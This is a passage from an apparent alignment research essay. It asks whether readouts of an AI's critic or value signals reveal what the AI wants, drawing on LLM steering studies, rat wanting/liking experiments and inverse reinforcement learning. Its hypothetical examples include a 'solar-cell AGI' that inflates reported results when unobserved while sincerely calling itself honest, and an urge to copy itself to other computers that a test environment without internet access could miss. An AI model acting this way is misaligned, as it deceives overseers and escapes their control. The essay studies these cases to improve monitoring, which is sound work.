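*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling 171 emotions, and used its internal activity on the stories to find a direction for each emotion. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each one an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

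Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" on the text of an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been choosing an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second. Across 35 emotions, the better a direction predicted preferences, the more steering with it changed them.

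However, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model which activity it would prefer without having it carry any of them out. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream* (2026) found that language models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but didn't consistently predict how well they did on tasks and made no detectable difference on complex agentic tasks. So a readout might show which job an AI would choose without showing how hard it would work at the job it was given.

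The closest match to a textbook critic is probably the "value axis", a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) derives it from conversations in which a player has to guess a hidden rule, by comparing the model's activity before and after the player satisfies the rule. The same direction also tracked whether the model expected to solve mathematics problems. Steering it upwards made the model more confident and less likely to go back and correct itself, and steering downwards did the opposite.

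Yet adding this direction to an option in a list didn't make the model choose that option more often. A related direction, which seems to represent how good something is, raised the rate only from 37.7% to 44.1%. The value axis affects whether the model carries on with what it is doing, but it doesn't seem to affect which option in a prompt the model chooses. The first effect is a bit like valence keeping or discarding a thought.

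Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. After training, the copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%, but the value axis gave that word the highest reading in only 36% of trials, up from 21%. Someone relying on the value axis would have missed most of the preference.

Another kind of intervention removes the signal. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, identified the units whose activity best predicted whether a model would solve a problem. They set the top 1% of these "value neurons" in a single layer to zero. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while removing random units left it at 74.6%. In one layer, the same operation hardly affected the recall of facts.

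This shows that the units matter for reasoning, but it is weak evidence that they represent value in a way that guides choices, because removing anything that reasoning depends on would also impair it. Xu and colleagues also warn that the units they picked may overlap with units that have very large activity. To show that a value signal guides choices, an experiment has to change what the agent chooses while leaving it competent.

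Berg and Kaiser (2026) make the most careful attempt to do this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They asked models to describe two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then had each model reread the finished text, and steered it along a positive or negative direction only while it processed the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The words were the same in every condition, so any difference had to come from the model's stored record of its own processing.

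In five of the seven open models, choices shifted in the direction of the steering, and stronger steering shifted them more. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, an open research model, positive steering raised the odds of choosing the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1. Berg and Kaiser also gave this model a tool that could cancel steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering.

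Earlier versions of the same model show that a value signal can exist without much influence on behavior, so finding one doesn't establish that it drives what the model does. The version trained only to predict text already had almost the same direction for valence, but the direction hardly affected its choices. Most of the influence appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

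It is also unclear whose valence this is. Steering passages about a visit by someone called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits did. It also changed the model's prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone. The model seems to store something like "this is a good place" and apply it to anyone who has to choose. A readout of such a signal could pick up what the model thinks people in general would like, along with anything it wants itself.

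### Changing the critic alone

Steering a language model changes how it represents an option, so it is hard to tell whether the option now seems better or seems like a different option. A separate critic avoids much of this problem. *Pref-CTRL*, by Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, describes one such method, RE-Control, in which engineers train an external value function on a language model's internal activity, then use it to push that activity towards higher values as the model writes. Swapping in a different value function would start to change the text straight away, even though the language model was the same.

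The same test works for any architecture with a critic. Engineers turn off learning, keep the actor, world model and inputs fixed, change the critic's output for one kind of thought, and check whether the agent's behavior changes immediately.

Suppose the engineers try this on the solar-cell AGI from the earlier example. When nobody will check, its critic scores reporting an inflated figure at +0.5 and reporting the true figure at +0.4. The engineers take a copy and lower the first score to +0.3. If the critic drives the choice, the copy should report the true figure the next time. If the copy still inflates figures, something else is making the decision. The engineers could then switch learning back on. A gradual change in behaviour would suggest that the critic trains the actor, as in PPO, without directly influencing what the agent does.

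Researchers should edit the critic's output rather than its weights, because many agents use one network for both the actor and the critic, and a change to the shared part would affect both. As a control, they should also make an equally large change to the score of an unrelated thought, just as the language-model researchers steered with random directions. If unrelated changes also make the AGI report true figures, the test provides no evidence about honesty.

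Adding 0.5 to every score would also help show how the agent uses them. An agent that picks the highest-scoring option would behave as before, because the order stays the same. In Byrnes's model, the agent keeps a thought if its valence is positive, so after the change it could keep and act on plans it would otherwise have dropped.

The result could also vary with the task. An AGI might consult its critic when it faces a new problem and act from habit on routine work, so engineers would need to run the test on both kinds of task.

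## Does valence measure wanting, liking or something else?

The critic's scores may not measure what an agent enjoys, even when they drive what it does. People often feel a strong pull towards things that give them little pleasure, such as repeatedly checking their phone. Animal experiments have separated the two, and valence in Byrnes's sense is much closer to the pull.

### Measuring a rat's pleasure

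Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, call the pull "wanting" (technically, incentive salience) and the pleasure "liking". They use quotation marks because they mean brain processes that can occur without conscious feeling.

According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge and his colleagues believed until the late 1980s that wanting and liking always went together. The usual experiments couldn't have shown otherwise, because researchers inferred how much a rat liked food from how much it ate, which food it chose or how hard it worked. Berridge and Robinson (1998) point out in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that these all measure wanting.

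Researchers measure liking by a rat's reactions to a taste. A tube delivers a little liquid directly into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to choose it or work for it. Sweet liquids make rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws. Bitter ones make them gape, shake their heads and rub their chins on the floor. A camera films the rat's face from below, and the researchers count these reactions in slow motion. Newborn babies also react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they learn to hide what they feel.

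This is a clever measure, but it only works for tastes. Nobody can drip freedom or a good reputation into a rat's mouth.

### Rats that like sugar but won't eat it

If dopamine produced pleasure, removing it should make sugar less enjoyable. To test this, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys the nerve fibres carrying dopamine to the striatum. Ten control rats received the same injection without the poison.

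Most of the poisoned rats stopped eating. Rats in this condition can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve even with food in front of them, so the researchers fed them by tube. Twelve ate nothing on their own for all 17 days. On average, these 12 had lost 90% of the dopamine in the main part of the striatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, a smaller part important for reward. Three had lost at least 99% in both.

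The 12 rats reacted to sugar about as positively as the controls did, and both groups reacted more to a stronger solution. The eight rats with the greatest dopamine losses in the main striatum had more positive reactions than the controls, averaging 5.9 against 3.3, but the three rats with almost no dopamine in either area did not show this difference. All the groups showed the normal signs of disgust at bitter quinine.

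Rats whose brainstem has been cut off from the rest of the brain still make these reactions, so the reactions might just be reflexes. But such rats can't learn to dislike a taste that has made them ill, so Berridge and Robinson tested whether the poisoned rats could. They gave eight of them and seven controls a new sweet liquid, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. After three pairings, both groups had switched from mostly positive reactions to mostly disgust. The three most depleted rats all showed more disgust than before, although one still made just as many positive reactions.

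The main result is convincing, even though the most extreme group had only three animals. It also suggests that rats can learn new dislikes without the dopamine signal that, on the standard view, trains the critic. Berridge and Robinson conclude that dopamine isn't needed to learn likes or dislikes, which goes a little further than the taste-aversion experiment, because it only tested whether a pleasant taste could become unpleasant.

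### More dopamine, and a spot for pleasure

*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes the opposite experiment. The mutant mice had 70% more dopamine than normal mice because they had only 10% of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine away after its release.

The researchers trained mutant and normal mice to run down a short runway to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. The mutants learned in fewer trials and left the start box sooner. During training they paused about once per trial, while normal mice paused about 15 times. Both groups ran at the same speed once the researchers subtracted pauses and detours, so the mutants weren't simply faster runners. But when the mice drank sugar water at three strengths, the mutants showed no more positive reactions than the normal mice.

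Electrical stimulation of the brain can increase wanting without increasing liking. Berridge and Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats, which made the rats eat eagerly while the current was on. Their reactions to the taste didn't become more positive, and if anything they showed more disgust.

Other brain chemicals do increase liking. *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), a summary from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, describes how Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug into different parts of the nucleus accumbens. In a "hotspot" of one cubic millimetre, the drug produced two to four times as many positive reactions to sugar as it did in neighbouring areas. It also reduced negative reactions to a bitter taste there by 25%. Outside the hotspot, the drug still made rats eat more at nearly every site, but their liking stayed the same or fell.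 The amount they ate was therefore not enough to show which injections increased liking.

The steering experiments on language models have a similar limitation. Researchers amplified a direction called "blissful" and counted which activities the model chose. Those counts measure something like wanting, even though the direction's name suggests liking.

### How often do the two come apart?

Some evidence from humans supports the split between wanting and liking. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites studies in which lowering people's dopamine reduced how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about getting them.

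The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* accepts that wanting and liking can separate, but argues that wanting normally follows the value of the reward. It attributes many of the exceptions to artificial interference with dopamine or to conditions such as addiction. This is a reasonable criticism, since the animal experiments above relied on poison, mutation, electrodes and injected drugs. For most of what a healthy animal does, measuring wanting probably gives a decent idea of liking too.

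Engineers would be interfering with a brain-like AGI all the time, though. Herd's "set value to max" button would directly raise a concept's value without changing what the innate drives reward. This is quite similar to stimulating a rat's dopamine system, and could produce an AGI that strongly pursues something its reward circuits hardly respond to.

Another challenge is that dopamine might make animals less sensitive to effort, rather than making food more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments in which changing an animal's dopamine didn't change which food it preferred when both were freely available. When the preferred food took work to get, more dopamine made the animal work harder for it. The mutant mice fit either explanation, because they had to run for their cereal. A high valence readout for a plan could therefore mean that the agent finds the goal very attractive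 or that it hardly minds the effort.

*Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* found that people with compulsive sexual behaviour experienced more wanting than other people when they saw sexual material, but no more liking. The researchers had expected the gap in wanting to grow as the material became more explicit, but it didn't. The results therefore support the distinction between wanting and liking, but only part of the theory that motivated the study.

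### Where Byrnes puts pleasure

Byrnes puts valence on the wanting side. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* he says that when cheese has incentive salience for someone, this basically means that paying attention to the cheese produces a positive-valence thought. He treats pleasure, which he calls hedonic tone, as a separate signal that the brain uses to calculate valence.

His simplest version of the calculation is a weighted average:

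valence = w × hedonic tone + (1 − w) × the critic's guess

The steering circuits produce the hedonic tone and set the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 when the circuits have their own information, as when a thirsty person feels water on their tongue, and close to 0 when they don't, as when someone works on a maths problem.

Suppose someone is cold and goes upstairs to get a sweater. Climbing the stairs is slightly unpleasant, so the hedonic tone is −0.2, but the critic's estimate is +0.6 because it predicts warmth. If w is 0.25, the valence is 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.6 = +0.40, so the person keeps climbing without enjoying it. The climb has only instrumental value, since its appeal comes from the sweater.

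During a massage, the hedonic tone stays positive, so the thought "I'm just relaxing" keeps its positive valence and stays in mind even though it doesn't lead to any action. The critic also learns from the massage, as it did from the first bite of cake, so the idea of booking another massage becomes appealing too.

Byrnes thinks hedonic tone can come from thoughts as well as from food and comfort, because innate drives can respond to what someone is thinking. On his view, a person lying in bed may get real pleasure from a thought that suggests they have high status. The joy of discovery could work in a similar way.

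He isn't very sure about his account of hedonic tone. He put much less thought into it than into the rest of his work on valence, and gave perhaps a 30% chance that within a year or two he would come to see it as wrong in an important way. He also says the weighted average is a simplification, and that the brain might add the two signals or combine them in some other way.

The account fits the poisoned rats fairly well. Their hedonic tone was intact, but something had gone wrong later, where the brain turns hedonic tone into motivation. Addiction is harder to explain, because many people crave a drug for years after they stop enjoying it much. If the critic learns from the valence that actually occurs, a drug that keeps feeling worse than expected should gradually lose its appeal. For example, if the critic's guess for taking the drug starts at +0.8, the hedonic tone is only +0.1, and w and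 the learning rate are both 0.5, the guess would fall to about +0.14 after ten doses.

Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug. They call this incentive sensitization, and it can last for months or years after someone quits. Byrnes's formula would need an extra term for it, perhaps one that multiplies the critic's guess. If so, engineers who read out the guess before the multiplication could see a modest +0.14 while the agent acted on a much stronger urge.

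### What a readout would get wrong

#### Addiction

A readout of the final valence would correctly show an addict's craving, but it would be a mistake to infer that the addict enjoys the drug or would choose to keep craving it.

A valence readout could sometimes do better than asking. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment where cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both were placebo, and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. They were working for a drug they couldn't feel, without knowing that they preferred it. A valence readout might have detected the preference, assuming that the low dose affected the valence of thoughts about that button.

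But the time and place of the reading would matter. According to Robinson and Berridge, flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes on a long flight until it is nearly over. Cocaine users also have a stronger dopamine response when they can prepare the drug with their usual equipment. An AGI might similarly have an urge that appears only where the AGI can act on it. For example, if engineers took all their readings in a test environment without internet access, they could miss an AGI's urge to copy itself to other computers.

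#### Disowned desires

Byrnes discusses smokers who want to quit in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. The thought of smoking has positive valence for them, but they notice that the urge to smoke is getting in the way of quitting, so the thought of *having the urge* acquires negative valence. Psychologists call a desire like this urge ego-dystonic, meaning that the person doesn't accept it as part of who they are. A desire that fits someone's picture of themselves, such as the wish to be honest, is ego-syntonic.

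A readout of one smoker might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Thought | Valence |
|---|---|
| Smoking now, with attention on the taste and the relief | +0.7 |
| Smoking now, as a friend would see it | −0.4 |
| Being someone who still gets urges to smoke | −0.6 |
| Telling a friend "I'm going to quit" | +0.5 |

The first two thoughts are about the same cigarette. Byrnes expects them to come up at different times, and the relative strength of their valences helps determine whether the person smokes. Averaging them to +0.15 would wrongly suggest that this smoker has only a mild interest in cigarettes. Someone who recorded only the first thought would miss the wish to quit, and someone who recorded only the last would expect the person not to smoke.

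#### Professed values

Byrnes thinks these self-reflective thoughts affect people's stated values more than they affect their actions. For example, the valence of the smoker's promise to quit comes largely from how a listener will take it.

Byrnes says that seeing oneself as honest makes an honest plan more appealing, but only on the margin, because other parts of the plan are often more noticeable. The solar-cell AGI could therefore sincerely describe itself as honest and still report an inflated figure when nobody will check. To predict what it will report, a supervisor would have to compare how much the thought "this is what an honest AI would do" adds to the honest plan's appeal with how much a better-looking result adds to the dishonest plan's appeal.

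Byrnes also suggests a way to tell a weak value from an empty claim. Many people say they value being a good friend but are bad friends anyway. Byrnes still counts it as one of their values if they feel bad about their failure, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. Otherwise, they were lying or confused when they said it. A readout could help detect the bad feeling by showing whether the thought "I let my friend down" has negative valence, but it would be less useful for someone who never lets the thought come up.

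### Which of these is what an agent wants?

*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and Robinson use wanting without quotation marks for an ordinary desire with a goal that the person could state, and "wanting" with quotation marks for an urge triggered by cues. A smoker can therefore want to quit and "want" a cigarette at the same moment. This fits everyday language, in which we would say that a smoker who is trying to quit doesn't really want to smoke.

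Byrnes relies less on this division. He thinks the wish for the oppressed to find justice and the wish to sit down after standing too long are the same kind of thing, since both are thoughts with positive valence. He regards it as almost a tautology that people do what has positive valence for them. Someone who does an unpleasant chore must find something about it motivating, even if only the idea of getting it over with. On this definition, the smoker wanted the cigarette when they lit it. That is useful for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't show that the craving reflects what the smoker *really* wants any more than the wish to quit does.

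A thought experiment from Byrnes gives one reason to care about the endorsed desire. Most people would at least briefly consider surgery that safely removed pain and hunger, but they would be horrified by surgery that removed their compassion. Byrnes uses this to explain why people call hunger an urge but see compassion as part of themselves, and he warns against concluding that the two have different origins in the brain. He may well be right about the brain, but an AGI might be able to perform this kind of surgery on itself. Its present urges would then be a good guide to its next action, but its attitudes to those urges would be a better guide to what it would pursue after editing itself.

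An agent may not have one settled set of endorsed desires. Byrnes points out that when a person starts to like a way of thinking, this changes how they judge everything afterwards. Two people with the same drives could reach different conclusions because they reflected in a different order, or one person could keep returning to the same conclusions without settling on one. Engineers could record what an AGI endorses today, but they couldn't simply calculate from this what it would endorse after a year of reflection.

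Of the three, pleasure is the weakest candidate for what a machine wants. The poisoned rats liked sugar but would have starved next to a bowl of it, so it would be odd to say they wanted it. Whether a machine feels pleasure could matter a great deal for how people should treat it, but it is a poor guide to what the machine will do.

### Telling them apart in a machine

A single valence score can't separate these three things. Engineers would need at least three kinds of record, and a test for each that doesn't depend on the others:

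| What to find out | What to record | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The signal from the built-in reward rules when an outcome arrives | Give the agent the outcome without making it choose or work |
| Wanting | The final valence of plans to get the outcome, after any amplification | Raise the cost and see how much effort the agent will spend |
| Endorsement | The valence of thoughts about having the desire or losing it | Prompt the agent to consider a change that would remove the desire |

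Suppose the solar-cell AGI keeps running extra simulations. The plan to run another one has a valence of +0.6, the reward signal when the result arrives is only +0.05, and the thought "I keep running simulations I don't need" scores −0.3. This would look a lot like a compulsion. If the plan's valence were still +0.6 but the reward signal were +0.6 and the thought scored +0.3, the AGI would seem to be doing something it likes and approves of.

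They should also log the critic's guess and the weight w separately from the final valence. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a high valence came from something good happening now or from an expectation about the future.

A machine need not have all of these parts. The textbook agent has a reward r, which is a bit like liking, and a value V, which is a bit like wanting. Hedonic tone in Byrnes's model affects what the agent does next, but r mainly serves to train the agent. If engineers switch off learning and then change r, a standard agent behaves exactly as before. Once a PPO agent has finished training, it can act without using r or V.

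In a simple setting, r and V also end up similar. The mouse in the first worked example learned a value of 0.9 for a light that led to a reward of 1. The two can diverge if the agent hasn't finished learning, if someone edits the critic, or if the agent's needs change, as when a rat short of salt suddenly seeks out a cue for a salty taste it has never liked. An engineer who wanted to avoid compulsions might try to keep V close to the actual rewards that follow, although a brain-like design with separate signals would make this harder.

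*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) argues that feeling is much more widespread in machines. Berg holds that a positive or negative feeling is identical to the calculation of whether things are going better or worse relative to a goal, so any system that learns this way has some experience. He treats wanting and liking as two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of experience, and leaves open whether liking involves a comparison with a goal.

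Berg's argument shows that a learning system needs to distinguish better from worse, but it is much less convincing as a case that the system must *feel* the difference. His main example, the temporal-difference error, also conflicts with his account of feeling. He says that an agent which fully expects a large penalty still feels bad when the penalty arrives, because it goes against the agent's goals, but the temporal-difference error at that moment is 0. If he is right about the feeling, it must depend on something other than that error, and engineers would need a different signal to detect a machine's displeasure.

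## Does a high value mean that something is wanted for its own sake?

An agent may value something only because it leads to something else. The mouse in the first worked example learned to value a red light it couldn't eat. So even a perfect readout of wanting wouldn't show whether the agent wanted a thing for its own sake or for what comes after it. In a simple agent, a little arithmetic can separate the two.

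### The key, the door and the cake

Suppose an agent picks up a key, puts it in the lock of a door and finds a cake on the other side. The cake gives a reward of 10, nothing else gives any reward, and the episode ends when the agent has eaten it. It is convenient here to count the reward in a situation as part of that situation's value, so a fully trained critic satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)]

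where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the situations that could come next, weighted by how likely they are. With γ = 0.9, the cake has a value of 10, the door 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the key 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

Someone who saw only these values might think the agent liked keys almost as much as cake. Rearranging the equation gives the reward in each situation:

r(s) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

| Situation | Value | 0.9 × next value | Recovered reward |
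|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Door | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Cake | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Now suppose the door jams half the time, and the episode ends with no cake when it does. The door's value falls to 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5 and the key's to 4.05. Both values have halved because the agent is less likely to get the cake, although it wants the cake as much as before and never wanted the key or the door for their own sake.

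The same ambiguity could confuse people who track an AGI's values over time. If the score for "ask a human for help" fell by half, they couldn't tell whether the AGI had come to dislike asking or had learned that people are often too busy to answer.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes learned value estimates as a mixture of what an agent understands and what it values. The paper's method, P-learning, takes the rewards as known and uses the agent's value estimates to work out what it must expect its actions to lead to. One goal may not be enough for this. In a maze with a single goal, the value of a square is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal, so two squares at the same distance have the same value, and the values can't show which of them an action leads to.

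Training an agent on more goals breaks these ties. In a small world of four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered an almost perfect model from agents trained on one goal when every move had a predictable result. They needed four goals when wind could disturb the moves, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

Engineers who know either an agent's rewards or its beliefs can work out the other from its value estimates. If they know neither, they have one equation with two unknowns. A value of 4.5 for the door and 10 for the cake fits an agent that doesn't mind the door and expects it to open half the time. It also fits an agent that is sure the door will open but finds opening it unpleasant, with a reward of 4.5 − 9 = −4.5.

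### What the subtraction needs

An agent's learned values still reveal more about its reward than its behaviour does. Inferring reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for a standard kind of optimal agent, any value function is compatible with the agent's behaviour, given a suitable reward, so behaviour alone does little to identify the reward. By contrast, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that an agent's Q-values, which score each action in each situation, nearly determine its reward. Rewards are also easy to calculate from Q-values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes one step, while getting Q-values from rewards takes a compute-intensive round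 of learning.

The subtraction always produces an answer, even when the critic is wrong. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, in discussing a method called IQ-Learn, that any set of Q-values defines some reward that would make those values correct. An untrained critic with random outputs would therefore produce a list of random "desires", and the mistake would not show up in the arithmetic. Engineers need to know in advance that the critic is accurate, what the agent expects to happen next, and how much it discounts the future.

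Suppose the critic's only error is to give the door a value of 6 instead of 9, perhaps because it is still learning. The inferred reward is then 6 − 9 = −3 for the door and 8.1 − 0.9 × 6 = 2.7 for the key, so the AI wrongly appears to dislike the door and to want the key for its own sake.

Errors like this do more damage when rewards are small compared with values. If γ = 0.99 and an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, each state has a value of 100, so a 1% error in one estimate is as big as the reward. The method in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) cuts off extreme recovered rewards and rescales the rest to keep training stable. This is sensible for training, but in a safety check it could hide an unusually strong desire.

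Engineers can just as easily be wrong about what the agent expects. If they didn't know about the jammed door, they would calculate a reward of −4.5 for the door and conclude that the agent dislikes doors. They need the probabilities that shaped the critic. These come from the agent's experience or its world model, and may be wrong about the real door.

A small mistake does little harm in this example. If the engineers think the door opens 55% of the time, they get −0.45 instead of 0. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in other cases the inferred reward can be very far from the true one, however small the error in the assumed probabilities.

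The reason is that a reward may depend on the outcome. Suppose an agent gets +2 when a jammed door opens and −2 when it sticks. If both are equally likely, the rewards average to 0, so the agent's values are the same as those of an agent that doesn't care about the door. If someone then oils the hinges so that the door always opens, the first agent gets an extra 2 every time and the second doesn't. This is a worst case, and it can't arise if the reward depends only on the situation and the action. Engineers who wrote the reward rules could check whether it does.

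Assuming the wrong discount factor also distorts the inferred rewards. If the engineers assume γ = 0.8 when it is really 0.9, the key and the door appear to have rewards of 0.9 and 1, as though the agent wanted them for their own sake. If they assume 0.95, the apparent rewards are −0.45 and −0.5. Skalse and Abate prove another strong negative result about inferring rewards from behaviour with the wrong discount factor, and they add that it can be hard to tell which discount factor produced a given behaviour.

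The builders of an AGI could look up its discount factor, γ, if it has one. A critic that predicts the next override, as Byrnes thinks the brain's does, may not have one. If the critic did not discount for delay at all, the key, the door and the cake would each have a value of 10. Applying the formula with γ = 0.9 would then give the key and the door false rewards of 1 each.

### Two agents that always do the same thing

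A designer can sometimes change an agent's reward without changing what it should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. The designer gives every situation a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds an extra reward to each move from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and engineers use it to encourage an agent on its way to a distant goal. Over several moves, the extra rewards add up to

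[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in the middle cancels. The potential is 0 once the episode has ended, so every complete route from the same starting point gets the same total, and the best route stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe in every environment. A plain bonus for picking up a key, for example, could teach an agent to pick it up and drop it forever.

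With shaping, agent B gets the bonus for picking up the key but loses it again later. Let Φ be 5 when the agent is holding the key and 0 otherwise. Agent B receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for picking up the key, loses 0.5 for each step it keeps holding it, and loses 5 when it puts the key in the lock or drops it. Agent A gets a reward only for the cake, and the door works properly for both.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
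|---|---|---|
| Value just before picking up the key | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Value of holding the key | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Score for using the key now | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Score for waiting one step first | 7.29 | 2.29 |
| Gap between using it and waiting | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Nobody could tell these agents apart by watching them. Yet A's value for holding the key is more than twice B's, even though only B is rewarded for picking it up. The level of a value is therefore a poor way to compare what two agents want, or what one agent wants before and after retraining. The gap in value between the options predicts the agents' choices, and it is the same for both.

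B does not want keys for their own sake either, even though the subtraction finds a reward of 7.29 − 0.9 × 3.1 = 4.5 for picking one up. If someone bricked up the door, B would gain nothing from a key, because the later penalties would total exactly 4.5 after discounting, whether it dropped the key or held it forever. Engineers who find a positive reward would have to check whether penalties elsewhere cancel it.

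Levels do matter to an agent that drops thoughts with negative valence, as in Byrnes's model. If Φ for holding the key were 9 instead of 5, holding it would score −0.9. The textbook agent would still use the key, but a brain-like agent might abandon the plan.

### A critic that scores everything at zero

Shaping can remove every sign of a goal from the critic's values, and this may happen by accident when people train an AI on human judgements. A common method is to show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. A program then fits a reward function to the answers, usually on the assumption that people prefer the clip with more reward.

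Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people comparing clips of an agent's behaviour judge how good its decisions were. In one of their examples, an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each last two steps, so both have a total reward of minus two, but the agent heads towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Most people would presumably prefer the first.

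If Knox and colleagues are right, the program has learned something other than a reward. It has learned the optimal advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores below 0. When agent A is holding the key, using it scores 0 and waiting scores −0.81.

Suppose engineers mistake these scores for rewards and train a new agent on them. It will learn to use the key, open the door and eat the cake, since anything else brings a penalty. But the most reward it can get is 0, so its critic will assign the key, the door and the cake a value of 0. Training on these scores is potential-based reward shaping with the original value function as the potential.

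A readout of this agent's values would suggest that it didn't care about anything. The subtraction wouldn't help much either, because it would show penalties for mistakes and no reward for cake. To see what the agent wanted, someone would have to compare its options at each step and notice that the best ones all led to the cake.

In practice the learned scores contain errors. If the best action scores slightly above 0 at every step of a loop, the agent can do better by going round forever than by finishing the task. Scores slightly below 0 can make it worth ending the task early. Knox and colleagues tested a correction in 90 small grid worlds by shifting the scores so that the best action in every situation scored exactly 0. Agents trained on the corrected scores then did as well as agents that took the highest-scoring action each time.

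Knox and colleagues think many methods for fine-tuning language models can be understood as making this mistake. If so, a brain-like AGI that learned mainly from people's judgements of its decisions could have very flat value estimates, whatever it was working towards.

### Can a means turn into an end?

In the cake example, calling something an end just means it brings reward directly. This definition is less satisfying for a brain-like AGI, because Byrnes expects it to judge plans by the values it has now, wherever they came from. The subtraction might reveal what brought reward in the past but not what the AGI would choose to keep if it thought hard about what it cared about.

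In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes expects value to spread from a goal to the steps that help achieve it. If keeping a to-do list helps bring about human flourishing, then after a few repetitions the thought of the list becomes appealing too. The algorithm he describes has no built-in way to mark the list as a means and flourishing as the end. Byrnes says an AGI reflecting on the meaning of life might therefore settle on the list instead of flourishing, but also might not. He has since withdrawn a longer passage on how the brain mixes means and ends, calling it wrong, confused or redundant, so it is unclear how much of this he still believes.

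He hopes the list will end up with some value, but less than flourishing has. The AGI would then have a good chance of favoring flourishing when it reflects. He would settle for less, as long as the AGI kept some of its good feelings about flourishing.

The example of the key, the door and the cake supports his view. Each step away from the cake multiplies the value by 0.9, and any doubt about whether the step will work lowers it further.

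But a means can have a higher value than any one of its ends if it leads to several of them. Suppose the key opens a pantry with three cakes, and the agent eats one per step. Reaching the first cake is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, which makes the door worth about 24.4 and the key about 22, while a single cake already on the table is worth 10. Money and computing power are useful for almost anything, so an AGI could easily value them more than any one thing it would use them for. Byrnes's claim still holds if we compare the key with all three cakes together, but a person reading a list of values wouldn't know to make that comparison.

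An agent may pursue a means before an end even when the means has a lower value, because the means may be closer. Suppose a critic has learned to give any key a value of 6 and any treasure chest a value of 10, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. A chest eight steps away is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.3, while a key one step away is worth 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. The agent goes for the key first, and if there are always more keys nearby, it may never get to the chest.

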